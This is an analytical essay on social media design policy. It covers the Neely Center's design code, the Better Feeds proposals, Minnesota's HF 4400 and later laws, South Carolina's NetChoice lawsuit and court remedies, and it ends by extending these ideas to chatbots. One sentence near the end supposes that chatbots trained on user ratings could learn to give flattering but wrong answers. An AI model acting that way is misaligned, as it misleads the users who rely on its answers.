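Motyl's clearest statement on policy is *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* (Motyl, Allen and colleagues, 2024), an article he wrote with four colleagues from the Integrity Institute and elsewhere. The institute is a professional body and think tank of more than 400 people who have worked on platform safety. Allen co-founded it, and Motyl was a resident fellow. The article reports that 77% of the institute's experts ranked transparency about the scale and causes of harm as the most critical policy step. It doesn't give the number who answered or the other options, so the figure is a guide to opinion within one professional group.

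The article examines three kinds of reassurance from companies. Instagram says that content about suicide and self-injury makes up less than 0.05% of what people view. At 0.05%, someone who sees 2,000 posts a month would see one such post a month on average, and a billion such users would account for a billion views a month. Meta reported removing 49.2 million Facebook posts for child sexual exploitation in 2023, but not how many people saw them before removal. Spending figures, such as TikTok's $2 billion for trust and safety, don't show whether the company's own recommendations caused the exposure. Motyl and colleagues want companies to disclose total exposures, how many people were exposed, how many were heavily exposed, and why the exposures happened.

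They apply the same standard to Motyl's own survey. They write that independent efforts such as the index are important but "insufficient", because these efforts lack platform data and are disconnected from how harmful experiences come about. A respondent can report seeing something hateful but usually can't know whether a friend shared it or an algorithm recommended it.

The authors say experts would choose transparency over mandated design because the safest design depends on the platform and on how problems show up there. A chronological feed, for example, is sometimes safer than an algorithmic one and sometimes not. This reasoning is in tension with a list of nine standards for every company that hosts social interactions.

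The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the code takes no position on legal mandates and calls for companies to publish experiments. Its central standard on ranking also lets platforms apply it differently. A video app and a neighborhood forum could both rank by quality as users perceive it but ask quite different survey questions. The more specific standards do conflict with the October article. Turning off autoplay for minors, for example, means the same thing on every platform, and a lawmaker who required it would be doing what the article advises against, at least as a first step.

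This reflects a disagreement about how much is already known. If company experiments have established that some designs are harmful almost everywhere, waiting for more disclosure exposes users to those designs for longer. But fixed rules will sometimes do damage if results vary a lot between platforms. The case for acting now is strongest for limits on mass messaging by new accounts, which affect few ordinary users, and weaker for ranking, where the evidence is mixed. Transparency helps only if customers, advertisers or regulators act on the bad numbers it reveals.

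### What Better Feeds adds

Motyl and Iyer set out a more detailed position in *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report for which KGI lists 16 authors, including Jeff Allen and Jonathan Stray. The report's goal is "long-term user value", meaning that a feed should serve what people want for themselves on reflection, not just what holds their attention at the moment.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute published two shorter guides to the proposals. *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) counts more than 75 US state and federal bills on algorithms since 2023. It criticizes two popular approaches: mandatory chronological feeds, which can expose people to more abuse and reward accounts that post constantly, and limits on personalization, which can make good material harder to find.

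The alternative proposed in *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide for platforms and EU policymakers, starts with disclosure. Companies would publish every source of data used in ranking, the weight of each value in the system, and the measures they use to judge the teams that build it. Publishing the weights would expose a platform that claimed to rank by quality but didn't. The measures used to judge teams matter because staff will build what their managers reward.

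On user choice, platforms would offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and would have to honor what people say they want to see or block. The version for US lawmakers makes such a feed the default for minors, while the EU guide makes it the default for everyone, with a non-personalized feed for minors if a platform lacks enough information about what benefits them.

Platforms would also have to run holdout experiments continuously, each lasting at least 12 months. If users who did not receive the year's design changes were more satisfied than everyone else, the company would have to publish that, and an independent auditor would check the experiment. This is far more specific than the code's request for results from "any meaningful design decision". However, a harmful feature introduced before the experiment would affect both groups, so comparing them would not reveal the harm.

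*Better Feeds* partly reconciles the code with the October article. It would give companies fixed duties to disclose, test and offer better defaults, but let them choose how to produce long-term value. It covers less than the code, leaving out rate limits and consent for sexual images. The two guides don't mention the code, though the Neely Center presents the report as an extension of its work on ranking.

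### AI and the center's work in 2026

The center has since extended this approach to chatbots with a Social AI Chatbot Design Code for AI companions, assistants and therapists, which aims to keep these products' practical benefits while reducing their social and emotional risks (Neely Center, 2026). It also announced $4 million over five years from the Knight Foundation and USC Marshall, partly for the indices and AI design codes. Fast and Iyer lead that program, and the January 2026 announcement does not name Motyl.

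Motyl is not known to have commented on either design code in 2026, and his known work on AI is from before then. In January 2024 he, Fast and the researcher Jimmy Narang analyzed survey data showing that 18% of US adults had used chat tools such as ChatGPT. That September his newsletter published a piece on whether people had exaggerated the effect of generative AI on elections, and in February 2025 he interviewed the psychologist Kurt Gray about using AI to moderate AI.

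## How lawmakers, companies and critics have responded

The code has had its clearest influence in Minnesota. In 2023 the state legislature directed the attorney general, Keith Ellison, to report on how technology affects young people, and gave his office a one-time grant that helped it enlist Iyer. In the foreword to the 2024 report, Ellison wrote that the work would not have been possible without Iyer's ideas, research and writing. State representative Zack Stephenson then put many of the recommendations into a bill, HF 4400, the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act.

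*Bill Summary H.F. 4400* (Hopkins, 2024), a nonpartisan analysis for legislators, described the bill as "based largely" on Ellison's report. According to the Minnesota House, Iyer also spoke in favor of the bill before a House committee, which approved it. Neither the bill nor the summary mentions the code, so the bill's link to the code is through Iyer and the report he helped write.

### Turning principles into rules

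The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4400* (2024) legally defined phrases that the code leaves undefined. It defined expressed preferences as a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous indication" of what a user wants from a platform. Neither time spent nor comments, reshares or similar reactions to posts that the user may think are poor could count. The bill would have required platforms to let users mark, in two clicks or fewer, whether a post was good and whether it was what they had asked for. It would also have required platforms to favor posts that fit users' expressed preferences and that a varied set of accounts rated highly.

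The bill restricted engagement-based ranking less than the code does, because its ban covered only content unrelated to a user's expressed preferences. If a user had asked for football, the platform could arguably still have used predicted comments to help choose among well-rated football posts.

The bill went further than the code on privacy. Its defaults covered every user in Minnesota, including adults. Only friends and friends of friends could have found a new user's posts, and the platform could not have encouraged the user to change that. This makes sense for a teenager on Instagram, but a local reporter joining X would have had to find the setting on their own before strangers could discover their posts. The bill also applied to any platform with more than 10,000 monthly users, though the center says the code suits large platforms better.

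The rate limits depended on how active other accounts were. Suppose the median account comments 5 times a day and the standard deviation is 10. The limit for established accounts would be:

median + 2 × standard deviation = 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 comments a day

Someone who wrote 40 comments could still have posted them all, but the platform would have had to reduce the effect of the last 15, for instance by showing them to fewer people. An account less than 30 days old would have had a limit of 5. Neither limit would have applied to exchanges that the other person had clearly started and welcomed.

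The limit for new accounts had a drafting flaw. The bill took the median across all account holders, not just active ones. On many platforms most accounts probably post no comments on a given day, which makes the median zero. Read literally, the bill would have stopped newcomers there from commenting for a month unless someone approached them first. The bill could have avoided this by taking the median among people who had commented that day.

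### What Minnesota enacted

HF 4400 did not advance past a second reading on March 18, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists it as dead. Parts of it became law through other legislation. The definition of expressed preferences is in the state's 2024 statutes (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2024), and the law has the same name as the bill.

The surviving duties are mainly about disclosure. Under Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must publish:

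- its limits on each kind of interaction per hour, day, week and month
- how it assesses quality and expressed preferences, and how much weight it gives them against other signals
- how active its users are, from the 10th percentile to the 99.9th
- how many notifications it sends, including between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.
- the conditions and results of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, as they affected viewing of or engagement with good, unwanted or rule-breaking content

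Legislators could base a future cap on the activity figures. In some respects these duties are more detailed than those in HF 4400, which didn't require disclosures about notifications at night.

The legislature dropped the rules that would have changed the products: the ranking requirement, the caps, the privacy defaults and the requirement that operating system makers pass on requests for stronger protection. A platform with no rate limits can presumably comply by disclosing that it has none. Ellison's 2024 report had warned that broad reporting requirements elsewhere had not had a material impact. Minnesota's requirements are unusually specific, which may help, but only if someone reads the disclosures and acts on them.

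The Minnesota Attorney General published a second report in February 2025, again written with Iyer's help. According to the report, legislators had objected that they didn't want Minnesota to be isolated. The report therefore included model bills that other states could adopt, including one on deceptive design and one on device-based age settings.

The next major law took a different approach. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, which the governor signed on May 26, 2026, protects children under 16. From July 1, 2027, platforms will need a parent's consent for a child's account and must start it on the most private settings. They may not show the child infinite scroll, autoplay, counts of reactions to their posts or most notifications. Children and parents can sue, and a reckless or knowing violation entitles them to at least $10,000.

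Several of these protections match the code, but the law relies on age estimation, which the code was meant to avoid. Once a new user has spent 25 hours on a platform within six months, the company must treat them as a child unless it is at least 80% confident that they are 16 or older. At 50 hours, the threshold rises to 90%. An adult whom the system rates at 85% would pass the first check but fail the second, and would then have 30 days to dispute the result or lose the account.

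The law also bans "profile-based" feeds for children, which use records of what a child has done online. It makes an exception for posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow. The ban would probably cover a model that uses a child's history to predict which posts that child would call worthwhile, although such a model is one way to follow the code's recommendation. It would not cover a quality score that is the same for every reader.

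Another Minnesota social media law requires mental-health warning labels, which are not among the code's nine standards. A legal challenge had put the law on hold by July 2026, according to Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026). Ellison was still defending it in August, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).

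### Uptake elsewhere

Evidence of the code's influence outside Minnesota comes mostly from the center. In its description of itself in the 2026 report by Chapman and colleagues, the center says the code has influenced legislation and litigation across US states, Britain and the European Union, and that civil society groups have used it in places including Kenya and Indonesia. The description gives no examples of laws or cases.

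USC Marshall reported in 2024 that the center had presented the code to people in the British government and at Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, and that Iyer was going to advise Ofcom on measuring people's experiences online. Build Up had discussed design rules with the governments of Kenya and Ghana. These contacts show access to officials, but only a regulation or consultation paper that cites the code would show influence. The documented contact with the European Commission was about Motyl's survey, which his team presented there.

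The center also lists a collaboration with the team behind *The Anxious Generation*, Haidt's bestseller about children and phones. Haidt signed the code, and the 2025 Minnesota report credits his book with galvanizing communities around the world, though that doesn't show how widely the code itself has spread.

Fast said in 2024 that technology companies were "beginning to use our design code", but named none. No platform is known to have adopted one of the standards and credited the code. Some platforms have features that fit the code, such as Facebook's "show more" and "show less" options, but these predate it. In slides hosted by the Minnesota House of Representatives, a former platform employee told legislators that platforms' existing work would comply with HF 4400 if companies rolled it out more widely.

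### The free-speech case against design rules

Industry groups and free-market advocates opposed HF 4400 from the start. Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the House committee that the bill was vague and "destined to lose in court". Singleton predicted that platforms would avoid lawsuits by hiding anything that might contradict a user's preferences, leaving people with a bland feed. CCIA (2024), another trade association, opposed the bill on free-speech grounds, as did Withrow in *Testimony in Opposition to Minnesota HF 4400*. Project DISCO also objected to the disclosure requirements and compared the bill to Florida and Texas laws that it thought rested on a misunderstanding of social media.

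The hardest objection to answer is that such rules interfere with the platforms' own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court wrote that platforms combine many voices into a "distinctive expressive offering" when they curate feeds. HF 4400 would have required them to favor content that a varied set of users rated highly. If a platform wanted to promote an accurate correction to a popular rumor, but most users rated the correction as low quality, the platform would have had to rank the correction lower than it wanted to, even for adults.

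According to the slides for the bill, users, not the state, would define quality, and rate limits would leave everyone free to read as much as they liked. This is a good answer to the fear that officials would favor one political side, but the company would still lose some of its editorial choice. Stephenson said the bill differed from laws that courts had struck down. No court has tested that claim on the ranking rule, because the rule never became law.

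### The dispute over "expressed preferences"

A phrase from the Minnesota bill has since come up in a federal court case in South Carolina. The state's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Code Design Act, which took effect on February 5, 2026. The act requires online services to take reasonable care to avoid specified harms to minors, turn off features such as infinite scroll by default for users they know to be minors, and publish an annual independent audit. Services must also let every user switch off personalized recommendations.

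NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Pinterest and Snap, sued within days. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the act an "unlawful censorship regime". In its March motion to block the law, NetChoice (2026) argued that the law forces radical changes in how websites speak and is unconstitutionally vague. The association also says that services will have to either censor lawful speech or collect sensitive personal documents to check ages.

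NetChoice asks how a service could know whether a young reader's discomfort at Anne Frank's diary would qualify as "severe psychological harm", which the act covers. It also asks whether "design features", a term the act doesn't define, could include font sizes and search bars.

South Carolina's *Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the act regulates conduct, not speech. The state contends that a feed that gives people whatever keeps them watching involves no editorial decision about content. It adds that companies have patented infinite scroll and autoplay, and that patents don't protect expression. The patent argument is weak, because an inventor can patent a printing press and a ban on presses would still restrict speech. The state's stronger argument is that its rules for minors are mostly defaults, which users can change. HF 4400's ranking rule would have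 been harder to defend, because it applied to adults and prescribed what a feed should favor.

NetChoice says that the act gives "no guidance" on what counts as an expressed preference. The state replies that the act defines it as a freely given and unambiguous choice, and excludes signals such as time spent, comments and reshares. The definition doesn't settle every case, such as which choice should prevail when someone taps "not interested" on a diet video at night and follows a diet account the next morning. But the state has the better argument on this phrase, because a law can survive this kind of challenge with some uncertain cases if its core is clear, and a user's choice from a menu of topics is clearly an expressed preference.

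South Carolina's wording is nearly identical to Minnesota's existing definition, which the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4138* (2026) reprints. Part of it also resembles the definition of consent in European data-protection law, so the two states could have had a common model for that part. The exclusion of time spent, comments and reshares is more distinctive, so South Carolina probably borrowed from Minnesota or from a bill based on Minnesota's. No known document shows how the wording reached South Carolina, and the definition does not appear in the Neely Center code.

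The privacy group EPIC sided with the state in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center in Support of Defendant* (2026). *South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design Act*, a guide by the law firm FKKS, lists NetChoice's motion as pending, and no ruling on it is known as of early December 2026.

Courts have disagreed about similar laws. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law requiring platforms to determine whether users were minors, as Law360's *Judge* (2026) reported. In March the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned much of an order blocking California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit has since allowed Florida to enforce its limits on children's use of social media, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media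 Teen Ban*.

In 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's limits on personalized recommendations for minors, the closest any ruling has come to the code's ranking standard. South Carolina's brief quotes the court's view that the free-speech analysis will "vary from platform to platform". The court accepted that NetChoice could not bring the free-speech claim on behalf of its members, whose algorithms differ. This favors states for now, but a company with detailed evidence about its own feed could still win.

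### Remedies ordered by courts

Lawsuits over harm to users can change products without a new statute. Chapman and colleagues report that by mid-2026, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, and a California jury had awarded $6 million against Meta and Google over one plaintiff's social media addiction. Snap and TikTok settled similar claims before trial.

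Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including settlements with tobacco and drug companies, and concluded that money alone rarely changes a company's conduct. They recommend that courts combine it with orders for changes to the product, better tools for users, and changes in how the company makes and checks its decisions. They expect some common remedies to disappoint, including employee training on its own and asking users to consent to targeted uses of their data.

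A court order binds only the company in the case, but it can be more precise than a law for the whole industry. A judge who has seen a company's internal experiments can prohibit the particular feature that caused harm. This partly answers the concern Motyl and four colleagues raised in 2024 that the safest design differs between platforms. However, the report's authors are not neutral, because four of the eight work at Tech Justice Law, which has represented plaintiffs in chatbot cases.

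### From feeds to chatbots

The remedies report covers AI chatbots as well as social media, because companies can gain from getting people to use either for longer. In May 2025, a court refused to dismiss the first lawsuit against a chatbot company, and Character.AI and Google later settled.

Several of the code's ideas transfer easily to chatbots. A chatbot can have safer defaults for minors and tools that limit time spent, and its maker can survey users and compare those who receive a new feature with those who don't. The standards on rate limits and trusted accounts are much less useful in a private conversation, where no stranger is trying to reach an audience. Consent for sexual images has to apply when a chatbot or image generator creates the picture, before anyone tries to post it. The 2025 Minnesota report calls for everyone involved to help reduce the creation and spread of such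 images.

Expressed preferences are also a weaker safeguard for chatbots than for feeds. On a feed, asking people what they think of a post can correct for a misleading click. But a chatbot's user may sincerely rate a flattering but wrong answer highly, so a company that trains on those ratings could reward flattery.

The Minnesota report adds two recommendations that have no close counterpart in the code: companies should limit chatbot designs that lead vulnerable people to think they are talking to a human, and they should not experiment on young people with high-risk AI systems. The ban on experiments would protect children from untested products but leave less evidence about which designs are safe for them.

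Motyl is not an author of the remedies report, and Ellison does not mention him in his forewords to the Minnesota reports. Motyl also has no documented role in the center's chatbot design code.
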